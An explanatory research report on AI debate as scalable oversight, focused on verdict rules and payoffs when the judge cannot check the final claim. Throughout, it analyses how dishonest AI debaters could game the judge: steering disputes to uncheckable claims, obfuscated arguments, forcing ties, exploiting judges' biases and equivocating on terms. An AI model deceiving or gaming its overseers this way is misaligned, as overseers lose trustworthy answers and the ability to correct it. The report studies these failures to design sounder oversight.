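# How to decide an AI debate when the judge cannot check the final claim

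## How a debate ends in a claim the judge cannot check

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's decision sets each debater's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), a paper from OpenAI. In the simplest version, each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Whether debate produces honest answers depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If it is, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie.

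Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when it reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly, and the losing side sees nothing more to say and resigns. The judge's confidence isn't enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports. Some debates never reach a statement the judge can assess correctly, but the debaters still need a reward.

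### Narrowing the dispute

In 2019 Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. They report in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that free-form debates went badly. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The team responded by making the debates recursive. In each round both debaters support their position with two to four short subclaims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, which follows the same steps. This continues until the debate reaches the limit on rounds or neither debater challenges an objection. The judge then decides the final round, and its winner wins the debate.

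Their worked example is a count of prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When asked to split that total between the two halves of the range, it has to include the extra prime in one of them, so it claims five primes up to 10, where there are four. When asked to split again, it claims two primes between 5 and 10. The judge can easily see that there is only one, 7. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that the same halving works on a range far too long for anyone to count, and the judge still has to test only a single number at the end.

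The possible lines of argument in a debate form a tree, and the debate follows one branch down to its last and narrowest claim, which this report calls the leaf claim. The proposer advances a claim and the challenger disputes it. The judge can decide the whole question from the leaf because of how the debaters reached it. If the top claim is false and the subclaims together imply it, at least one subclaim is also false, and a challenger that knows which one will pick it. The challenger gives up the other subclaims by picking one, so if the leaf turns out to be true, the judge may conclude that the challenger had nothing better to attack. Irving and colleagues proved a formal version of this. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time (computation that grows only moderately with the size of the question) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect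 play at Go with a cap on the number of turns.

### A code change and a version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a debate might go in software. One AI system, the proposer, writes a large pull request (a set of changes to a program that someone must approve before they take effect). A second system, the challenger, reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. The challenger disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying that the library does not behave that way. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The challenger answers that production, the live environment where the code will run, has a different version of the library than the one documented.

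In the paper, the human judge looks up the version and rewards the right debater without having to understand the whole pull request. Suppose instead that the judge has no access to production, perhaps because the servers belong to a client, and has only the transcript and the documentation. The proposer claims that production runs the documented version, and the challenger denies it. A debater could paste in a server log, but the judge couldn't tell a real log from an invented one. The debate has narrowed the dispute to a single fact that would settle it, but the judge cannot check that fact.

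### An oracle at every leaf

The formal theory of debate has no such judge in it. For their proof, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that takes any statement and returns one bit, true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. In their definition, the correct answer to leaf question i is

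z_i = O(u_{S_i}),

where O is the oracle and u_{S_i} is the piece of the underlying proof that the leaf concerns. This guarantees that every leaf has an answer, and it also makes the oracle's answer right by definition. The payoffs rely on both. In the prover-estimator protocol, where one debater puts probabilities on the other's subclaims, the final round's payment depends on the gap between the oracle's bit and the last of those probabilities. Without the bit there is no number to pay out.

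This idealisation is reasonable enough for the theorems, which concern how far a debate can extend the reach of a judge who can check the final claim. But a training run needs a reward for every debate it keeps, including those that end in a claim about a server the judge cannot access.

The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* comes closest to the missing case. It lets the oracle reply "I don't know" as well as yes or no. But its model also includes a program that takes any question the debaters' heuristics can answer and breaks it into steps that human judgment can answer. "I don't know" can therefore occur partway down the tree but not at the bottom, where the judging procedure has one branch for a correct step and one for an incorrect step.

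Other theoretical work deals with oracles that answer wrongly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that the oracle will probably be flawed in practice, since AI developers usually train a model to imitate human judgments from a limited sample. They leave open which computations a debate could still verify with such an oracle. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving assumes that the human is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, and lets the challenger overwrite that fraction of the answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can then win only with an argument that survives that many errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) similarly tolerates a small share of wrong oracle answers, but uses a single AI system with no opponent.

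These results could cover the locked server if the judge guessed and bad guesses counted as errors, but only if bad guesses are rare among the questions where debates end. Irving points out that the questions trained debaters steer toward may look nothing like the ones people ordinarily get, and most of them could fall inside the small fraction where human judgment fails. In most code reviews a library version is easy to look up, but a debater that benefits from the judge's ignorance has an incentive to end the debate on one that isn't.

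### Why judges get stuck

The version number is a fact the judge has no access to, though the debaters may well know it and an engineer with a login could look it up. In the simplest example, from Irving and colleagues, it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. They designed one of their test games around this problem. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel, about which it cannot lie.

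A judge with full access may still lack the skill to check the final claim. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of people who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether or how it will run. The skill needed depends on which claim the debaters end up disputing. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and must decide whether there is only one "free functor" from sets to groups. If both debaters accept that this functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that nothing has two left adjoints, the judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. But if the challenger disputes the claim that left adjoints are unique and no rounds remain, the same judge cannot settle the dispute. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach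 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate usefully amplifies a judge's abilities only above some minimum level of capability.

Ambiguous wording can keep a judge from checking a claim even when the judge has both access and skill. The last claim in the prime-counting debate was about primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, it does contain two primes and the dishonest debater's claim is true, but then the debater has counted 5 twice and the mistake is in how the counts were combined. Asking whether the range includes 5 resolves the ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues had more trouble with a problem about an iceberg that floats in a tub and contains a large air bubble. When the air escapes, "the displacement of the iceberg" increases if the phrase refers to the remaining ice, but not if it refers to the ice and air together. The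 dishonest debater switched between these readings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. To counter this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent could know which reading would be convenient.

Some questions have no known answer. Barnes and colleagues tried one about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos show beyond doubt what the toy does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why, and the team decided to avoid questions of that type. If a debate had ended in a claim about the cause, neither the debaters nor the judge could have checked it.

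Finally, the judge may have too little time. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Such a judge cannot check a final claim that a competent person would need an afternoon to settle. The debate can also run out of moves. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 moves about a game whose outcome depends on longer lines of play. The judge can follow every move, but the game is still unfinished when the debate ends.

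The judge could check some of these claims with a login, an expert's help or a free afternoon. None of those would help with the slinky, and the iceberg claim needs rewording before anyone can check it. Whether the debaters know the answer also matters, and they plausibly do for the library version. A payoff can reward debaters for honestly reporting what they know, but it can't produce the answer if neither of them knows it.

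These cases all differ from one where the judge can check the final claim and it is true, but the argument above it is false. Suppose the proposer claims that 91 is prime because no number in any of several ranges divides it, and the dispute narrows to whether 5 divides 91. The judge easily confirms that it doesn't, so the proposer wins, even though 91 is 7 times 13. A good challenger would have steered the dispute to 7. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same argument to the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is composite, but no known method finds its factors in reasonable time, so the challenger can only guess which range to dispute. If one of q subclaims is false at each of d levels, random guesses reach the false final claim with probability 1/q^d, which is one in a million for ten ranges and six rounds. This is an obfuscated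 argument, one that both debaters know is flawed although neither can find the faulty step.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes another way a debate can reach a wrong verdict. A debater defines the same term differently in different subclaims, and if the judge looks only at leaves, nobody may notice the mismatch. A rule for uncheckable leaves fixes neither this problem nor the previous one, because in both the verdict is wrong even though the judge can check the leaf and get it right.

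### Verdict rules and payoffs

A verdict rule determines each debater's reward from how the debate ends. When the judge can check the final claim, the obvious rule is that the debater who is right about it wins. When the judge cannot, the debate's designer has to choose a rule, and training will push the debaters toward whatever that rule rewards. Barnes and colleagues had the judge say whether a claim was more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it, so the judge could not answer "can't tell". They also wrote that they were unsure what the criteria for resolving a debate should be.

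To compare rules one needs a common scale. A win pays +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and unless a rule departs from zero-sum play the challenger gets the negative of what the proposer gets. Irving and colleagues floated a graded version of the same thing, in which the judge awards Alice any score a between −1 and 1 and Bob gets −a. Some rules make the payoff follow the judge's credence p, the probability between 0 and 1 that the judge gives to the leaf claim being true. The proposer then receives 2p − 1. That is what it would earn on average if the judge drew the verdict at random, ruling for the proposer with probability p:

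p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

The proposer gets the same reward for a credence of 1 as for a win, for 0 as for a loss, and for 0.5 as for a tie.

In the locked server example, a judge who has seen many software projects might think it 70% likely that production runs the documented version. If the judge follows a best guess, the proposer gets +1, or 2 × 0.7 − 1 = +0.4 if the reward scales with the judge's credence. If the rule is to declare a tie, both debaters get 0 whatever the judge suspects. A burden-of-proof rule fixes in advance which side loses when a claim stays unsettled. If that side is the proposer, it gets −1 despite the judge's 70%. A scoring rule has the debaters state probabilities and rewards them for accuracy, so the result depends on the probabilities they gave and on what the rule treats as the truth. Under an outside check, someone who can answer the question, here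 an engineer with a login, settles it, and the proposer gets +1 or −1 depending on what the engineer finds.

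## Following the judge's best guess

The simplest way to settle a final claim that the judge cannot check is to have the judge guess. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, how a judge should decide debates so that honest debaters win. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied the next day that if no time is left, the judge should make a best guess after looking at what both sides said. If time is left and neither side uses it to challenge the other, the judge may infer something from that too.

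Christiano meant a cautious guess. If a debater asserts X because of Y and Z, and the debate allows no further rounds, the judge should accept the argument only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise, the judge in a very short debate should rely on priors (the beliefs the judge brought to the debate) and have low confidence about anything that is hard to establish directly. Christiano wrote that "I don't know but I suspect X" is then a better answer than "definitely X".

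Christiano's reason is that doubt about a leaf should carry up to the claims above it. Suppose the judge thinks it 70% likely that production runs the documented version of the library. If the pull request is correct only when three such facts hold, each 70% likely and independent of the others, the judge should give the whole claim a credence of 0.7³, or about 34%. An opponent who called the pull request doubtful therefore gave a better answer than a debater who called it certainly correct. Christiano made this point when Demski worried that a dishonest debater could argue in a circle too large for the debate to expose. A judge who reaches the end of such an argument and finds nothing self-evident should stay very uncertain about all of it.

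Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, the final round decides the whole debate, so the judge's doubt is not carried upward in this way. A judge who is 70% sure of the final claim gives the proposer the same victory as a judge who is certain. At the depth limit, when no rounds remain, Barnes and colleagues still let the debaters object to each other's arguments, but neither can concede or challenge an objection, so the last objections reach the judge unanswered. The organisers tell the judge that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and truthful, and the judge reads the transcript of every round but concentrates on the final one.

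Christiano acknowledged that these rules ignore the original disagreement once the debate has moved to a smaller one. He said the team had since changed them. After settling the smaller dispute, the debaters would return to the larger one and either offer new arguments or concede, and a debater who had made an untenable claim would be penalized. His argument about uncertainty fits the revised rules much better than the 2019 rules.

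### Paying for a win or for a credence

Vanessa Kosoy, who also replied to Demski, thought the judge should give an honest opinion too, and suggested a payoff that reflects the judge's uncertainty. The judge states a probability p1 that the first debater's answer is correct and a probability p2 that the second debater's is. The first debater receives p1 − p2 and the second receives p2 − p1. When the two take opposite sides of a leaf, p2 equals 1 − p1, so the first debater receives 2p1 − 1, which is the proportional payoff.

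Winner-takes-all instead gives the proposer +1 whenever p is above 0.5. In the locked server example, that is the difference between +0.4 and +1.

The two rules differ most when the judge is nearly undecided. Under winner-takes-all, a debater that raises the judge's credence from 0.49 to 0.51 wins instead of losing and gains 2 points. Under the proportional rule, the same change gains it 0.04. Winner-takes-all thus rewards a small lead in plausibility as much as a proof, so a debater does best to spend its effort where the judge is nearly undecided and a slightly smoother sentence could decide the debate.

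Winner-takes-all does, however, give the debater on the true side a higher average score when the judge is calibrated. Suppose claims the judge rates at 70% turn out true 70% of the time. The debater on the true side then wins 70% of these debates and loses 30%, for an average of +0.4. Under the proportional rule, that debater gets +0.4 in 70% of them and −0.4 in the rest, for an average of +0.16.

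| Judge's credence in the leaf | Proposer's payoff, winner-takes-all | Proposer's payoff, proportional | Average for the side that is right, winner-takes-all | Average for the side that is right, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | +1 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.0004 |
| 0.70 | +1 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| 0.90 | +1 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.64 |

At any one credence, the proportional rule only shrinks the rewards and the errors together. It has an advantage over winner-takes-all when a training run mixes different kinds of debates, because debates where the judge's credence is near 50% barely affect what the debaters learn. Under winner-takes-all, those debates count as much as the ones where the judge is nearly certain.

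### Steering towards a favourable leaf

The debaters pick the leaf, but all of these averages assume that nobody picks it with the judge's opinion in mind. Neither Christiano nor Kosoy works out how following the judge's best guess affects that choice, but the effect can be derived from the payoffs.

Suppose the proposer's argument consists of steps that the judge cannot check, and the judge would give step i a credence of p_i. The challenger decides which step to dispute and does best to dispute the one with the lowest p_i. The proposer can foresee this, so it should choose the argument whose least plausible step is as plausible as possible. Under the proportional rule its payoff is

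max over arguments of (min over steps of (2p_i − 1)).

This expression has no term for whether the steps are true. Truth affects the payoff only through steps the judge can check, where the judge's credence goes to 0 or 1.

For example, a correct pull request might rest on three true facts about production. The judge would give them credences of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, the last because it concerns a rarely used setting that sounds odd. The challenger disputes the third fact. Although the challenger is wrong, it scores +0.2 under the proportional rule and +1 under winner-takes-all.

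The two payoffs differ in how they treat a debater that knows it is wrong. Under both, it gets −1 on a leaf the judge can check. If it can move the debate to an uncheckable leaf where the judge gives its side a 30% probability, it gets −0.4 under the proportional rule, so it gains from the move even though the judge leans the other way. Under winner-takes-all it still gets −1 there, and gains only if it finds a leaf where the judge leans towards it. The judge's calibration gets worse under both rules. A judge who is right about 70% of ordinary library versions may be right about far fewer of the ones on which a debater chose to end the debate.

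There is some evidence that language models choose positions to suit the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 moral and other subjective questions on which four models held consistent views. Before a debate, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. They were choosing a side of a whole question, not a leaf. They also hadn't been trained to win, and such training might strengthen the habit. The experiment also gives some support to honest debate, since the models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they believed.

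### When telling the truth loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of a judge with limited patience. In their model the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity f that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. They give answers a1 and a2, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them on the revealed features, and ends with an estimate f̂ of the quantity. The first debater then receives

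u1 = |f̂ − a2| − |f̂ − a1|,

and the second receives the negative of that. Each debater wants the judge's final belief to be closer to its own answer than to its opponent's. If the answers are 1 ("true") and 0 ("false"), the formula reduces to 2f̂ − 1, the same as Kosoy's payoff for a disputed leaf.

The debaters never lie in this model, because the judge could check any one feature and penalise a false statement. But the judge reliably reaches the truth only if the debate is long enough. If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the judge reaches the truth. Kovařík and Carey prove that if f depends on just one more feature, the outcome can be as wrong as possible in the worst case, and wrong by ½ on average.

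This can happen with conjunctions. Suppose a claim is true only if five independent conditions all hold, the judge gives each condition even odds, and all five do hold. Each debater may reveal three features. The honest debater, who answers "true", reveals three of the conditions, while its opponent reveals only irrelevant features. The judge must still guess the other two conditions, so its credence in the claim is ½ × ½ = ¼. The honest debater gets −0.5 under the proportional rule and loses under winner-takes-all. It would have done best by answering ¼, the judge's credence, even though the claim is true.

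A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that drops the judge's belief to zero until the opponent uses a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. With enough such problems, the judge runs out of patience before the honest side has made its case and decides based on a surface impression.

Honest debaters do better in the model when each argument supplies independent evidence. The judge's final log-odds are then the prior log-odds, plus the evidence one side presents, minus the evidence the other presents. A judge who is 70% confident in the claim has odds of 7 to 3, so to reverse the guess the challenger needs evidence more than 7/3 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Evidence the judge can trust doesn't have to be very strong to do this. But a server log that the judge cannot tell from a forgery is about as likely whether the claim is true or false, so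 it should hardly change the judge's odds.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves a result about debates in which statements carry no penalty. In the worst equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone, the transcript gives the judge no information, and the judge errs exactly as often as before the debate. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. This is a worst case, and in recursive debate a lie higher up can be penalized because an opponent can expose it. At the leaf, however, a lie about the server carries no penalty if nobody will ever look, so the judge's best guess may be little more than its prior.

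### Demski's objections

Demski thought that judges who report their honest opinion make poor trainers. Such a judge does not rule against a debater for getting caught in a lie unless that changes the judge's mind about the answer. Early in training, when both debaters say many false things, a debater may therefore get no reward for exposing a false statement. In reply, Kosoy suggested supplying other training data, for instance by first training the debaters on debates between people.

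In OpenAI's debates, both sides knew how long the debate would be. Demski pointed out that a debater could therefore save an indefensible statement for the end, when nobody could criticise it. One step before the end, it could make a statement that takes more than one step to refute, and the same reasoning applies to earlier steps. He proposed ending debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round, so that the expected time remaining would never change and every statement would face the same expected scrutiny.

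Christiano replied that the judge's scepticism already deals with last statements. When no rounds are left, the judge has little confidence in a claim that isn't self-evident, so a debater gains little by making a bold one. He thought debate would not work if it ended at a random point. He did not say why, but one difficulty is that the debate may end before the honest debater reaches the flaw. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, a debater that needs six more rounds gets them only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. Otherwise, the judge has to guess about a larger claim, which is probably harder.

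His reply depends on judges discounting last statements as much as they should. Kovařík and Carey show that even a judge who reasons correctly from the revealed features can favour the last speaker. In one of their examples, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, and the judge expects nearly all of them to equal 0. Each newly revealed 1 switches the judge from being nearly certain of one answer to being nearly certain of the other, so whoever speaks last wins. They suggest reversing the order of speaking to see how much the payoffs change, a test that would also suit debates about real questions. A large change means the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Carro and colleagues found a significant advantage for the second speaker when their model debaters took turns, but their questions were subjective and had no correct answers, so they could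 not measure the harm.

The other objection is that a judge who knows which debater answered first can favour that debater without weighing the arguments. If the second debater must give a different answer, a competent first debater will almost always have taken the better one. Suppose first debaters have been right in 95% of past debates. On a leaf that nobody can check, the first debater can then expect a credence near 0.95 and a proportional payoff of +0.9, even if it has just started to lie. Demski feared that the training signal would get worse as the debaters got more honest.

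Christiano disagreed that this undermines the basic approach. Under his rules, a debater that justifies its claims beats one that neither justifies nor challenges anything, so the first speaker cannot rely on its reputation. That answer is convincing as long as a justification can lead to something the judge can check. No justification can do that on an uncheckable leaf, and reputation may be most of the judge's evidence there.

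The more practical remedy is to have neither debater choose an answer first. Rohin Shah, another participant, suggested having both debaters answer at the same time and drawing new answers whenever they agree. Kosoy preferred yes-or-no questions with sides assigned in advance, so that the judge cannot infer from the positions which debater had first choice. Demski accepted that assigning sides would greatly reduce his concern, but noted elsewhere that few questions are simple enough for a yes or no.

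### When judges share a mistake

Random mistakes are easier to fix than systematic ones. If eleven judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right about a leaf, their majority is right 92% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each judge's chance to 30%, the majority is right only 8% of the time. Irving draws the same distinction in his work on systematic human error. Asking the same question again can average out random mistakes, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions, which isn't possible once a debate has narrowed to one leaf.

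Experiments suggest that debate can correct some mistaken priors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a payoff of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the debater on the true side would have averaged −0.17 if the judges had followed their priors, and +0.15 after they read the debate. This supports asking for the judge's verdict after the debate rather than before, though the wrong side still wins more than four debates in ten. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 started out more accurate and improved from 64.2% to 71.1%.

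Debaters can also push a judge's guess the wrong way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case meant to anchor the judge. These tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. With winner-takes-all payoffs, this shift raises that side's average payoff by 0.17 per debate. The study kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so untargeted rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But a debater in training can search for tactics that work, and may learn judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors.

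This weakness remains even when the rest of the debate has better rules. In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), honesty is a dominant strategy (the best one whatever the opponent does), and the challenger can efficiently find a flawed subclaim if the main claim is false. But the human judge still has to recognise the flaw, and the false claim wins if the judge's best guess is that the subclaim is fine.

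Irving proposes letting the challenger overwrite a small fraction ε of the human's answers, so that a proposer could no longer win just because the judge happens to have one prejudice in its favour. The challenger must choose which answers to overwrite before it knows where the debate will lead, and writing out that choice for every possible question would take far too long. Irving therefore saves a copy of the challenger at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the human, the organisers ask the copy whether to reject the human's answer. They also test the copy on sampled questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

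Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human's. Dai also doubted that good arguments would survive the overwriting. The answers relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the challenger might be able to overwrite them all. In the locked server example, it could overwrite the judge's 70% guess about the library version, and a proposer whose whole case rested on that guess would lose, even if it was right.

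Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could check some of the human answers to estimate ε roughly. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little. He called this option "not amazing". The ε chosen this way would depend on when debates stop being useful, and the judge's real error rate on the leaves where debates end could still be higher.

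## Declaring a tie or leaving the question open

A judge who cannot check the final claim can also decline to pick a winner. Samuel Bowman, who worked on debate at New York University and Anthropic, made the strongest case for this in his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wants AI systems to answer factual questions that no person could answer alone, and he cares more about whether the answers are right than about how many there are. For example, a model might propose molecules to test against a new disease, but a tentative proposal is not much help if nobody has reason to trust it.

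In Bowman's version of debate, the judge reports a confidence in each of two answers, and the debaters' rewards depend on these numbers, much as under the proportional rule. The judge should settle on an answer only after seeing fully satisfactory reasons for it. If a debater's case has a gap, the judge should report 50-50, even if that debater answered every objection and was clearer and more cooperative. In the locked server example, a judge who would privately bet 70% on the documented version reports 50%, and both debaters get 0. Many debates will end this way, which Bowman accepts as long as the judge is right in the others.

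This gives the judge two protections against a false answer: the strict standard and an opponent looking for flaws. Bowman calls them somewhat redundant but wants both, because a judge who only checked one system's proofs would have to reason almost infallibly. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes a research agenda by Bowman and Tamera Lanham that calls undecided debates "graceful failures". Leaving a debate undecided is meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, since the judge doesn't have to reward an argument just because nobody could refute it.

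The strict standard doesn't suit recursive debate, because a single leaf never contains the complete case the judge demands. The Anthropic-NYU agenda avoids this problem by dropping the tree and having the judge assess the whole argument. Bowman concedes that this approach fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, which is the kind of question recursion was meant to handle. In a recursive debate, the judge could instead apply the standard to the leaf alone.

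### What the NYU judges got right

Bowman's evidence came from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023). People played every role, because language models were not yet reliable enough debaters. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on NYU's debate team. Two debaters argued about a science fiction story that the judge had not read, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop or accept a small penalty to continue. For comparison, judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

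Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with one adviser. Some questions were faulty or arguable, so the best achievable score was probably about 92.5%. Bowman found the result reassuring, but was worried that after months of practice the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases. Michael later noted in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the study covered only one domain.

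The judges were not following Bowman's standard. Their score rewarded them for reporting their actual confidence, so a judge who was 70% sure of an answer did best to say 70%. Their results still give a rough estimate of how well a strict standard would work. Judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. If Bowman's confident errors are the wrong answers at that level, these judgments made up slightly more than half of the debates. Counting only these judgments would have raised accuracy by four percentage points but left nearly half the debates unresolved. Judges who set out to be strict might do better, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before the debaters could refute each other.

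The standard depends on judges noticing their own doubt. Rohin Shah and Abram Demski disagreed about this in the comments on Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Demski had argued that a one-step debate rewards the most convincing argument, true or not. Shah replied that this happens only because the judge has to choose. If the judge could say "I don't know", one step would be enough for any problem whose solutions the judge can verify. Demski answered that people are too easy to manipulate. He imagined a judge who approves any travel route the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length, and who would never think to say "I don't know". The overconfidence in the NYU study supports Demski's view.

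### Kinds of tie

"Tie" can refer to several payoffs. Shah suggested that after an "I don't know", either neither debater gets a reward or they split it. The difference depends on what a loser gets. If a winner gets 1 and a loser gets 0, splitting the reward gives each debater ½, while withholding it gives both 0, the same as losing. On a scale from −1 (losing) to +1 (winning), those results become 0 and −1. But if a winner gets 1 and a loser gets −1, both options give each debater 0.

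The designer can also penalise both debaters, or discard the debate and perhaps start again with a new question. A coin flip gives the same average reward as a split, but adds noise.

In the earlier forum discussion about judging, Demski proposed deciding ties in favour of the first debater. He wanted the second debater to look for a different answer in debates where both sides would otherwise give the same one. Applied to a leaf, his tie-break awards the first debater +1 whenever the judge can't check the claim. It therefore works like a burden of proof on the second debater and gives the first a reason to seek out uncheckable claims.

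### Why a losing debater wants a tie

Judges sometimes err even about claims they can check, so a debater on the wrong side of a checkable leaf may still win with some probability w. Its expected payoff there is then 2w − 1.

If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, a debater whose chance of winning, w, is below one half gains by making the final claim uncheckable. With a 10% chance of winning, doing so raises its expected score from −0.8 to 0.

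Trying to force a tie can be worthwhile for a debater even if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability s, and the debater always loses if it fails. The attempt is then worth s − 1, which is better than 2w − 1 whenever s is more than 2w. A debater with a 10% chance of winning therefore gains from any tactic that has more than a 20% chance of leaving the judge unable to decide.

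In 2019, Barnes and colleagues listed "forcing a draw" among the open problems with their rules, since a dishonest debater might delay or cause confusion, and they thought cross-examination might give it new ways to do so. It could also use an obfuscated argument. They expected to find such strategies by experiment and then change the rules to remove them. One of their rules would have made the problem worse if ties had scored 0. When the debaters had challenged several objections, the organisers let the dishonest debater choose which one the next round would be about, to make the test harder. That debater could then have picked the objection the judge was least able to check.

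Following the judge's best guess tempts debaters to look for uncheckable claims that merely sound plausible. A tie removes that temptation because all uncheckable claims get the same score, but this also means that true ones score no better than false ones. If the judge can't check one of the three facts about production that the correct pull request rests on, the challenger can dispute that fact and get 0 instead of losing. A proposer with a false claim can also avoid a loss by putting the falsehood in a step nobody can check. The proposer is sure of getting +1 only if every step of the argument can be checked.

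This also weakens Bowman's case for trusting the debates that are resolved. Suppose the wrong side would lose 90 of 100 debates if the judge settled them all. If that side can tell when it is losing and turns half of those losses into ties, 45 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones remain, and accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. If it turns 80 of the 90 into ties, accuracy falls to 50%. The debater on the right side can also force ties when it is losing, and if both sides do so equally well, accuracy stays at 90%. So accuracy among the resolved debates depends on which side is better at forcing ties. The share of unresolved debates may also grow as the debaters learn.

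At least when payoffs are zero-sum, the opponent has a reason to resist a tie. The opponent of a debater who has a 10% chance of winning and wants a tie has a 90% chance, and so wants to keep the dispute on something the judge can check.

### Penalising both debaters

If each debater loses 1 point for a tie, a debater with a 10% chance of winning no longer gains from tying, because continuing the debate is worth −0.8 points on average and a tie is worth −1.

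| What follows a tie | Payoff to each debater | Change for a debater with a 10% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Split reward or coin flip | 0 on average | +0.8 |
| No reward, where losers also get none | −1 | −0.2 |
| Both penalised as losers | −1 | −0.2 |
| New debate between equally matched debaters | 0 on average | +0.8 |

A debater that is certain to lose gets −1 with or without a tie, so it can threaten to force one without lowering its own score. Its opponent would fall from +1 to −1 and may drop a damaging objection to avoid that. If a tie instead gave each debater −1.5, the losing debater would give up half a point by carrying out the threat, but its opponent would also have more to lose from a tie.

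In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), Kovařík argued that penalising both sides when the judge is confused would also discourage honest criticism. In Kovařík's example, a debater has found a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says the debater will mention the flaw if confusion means a draw, but not if it means both lose.

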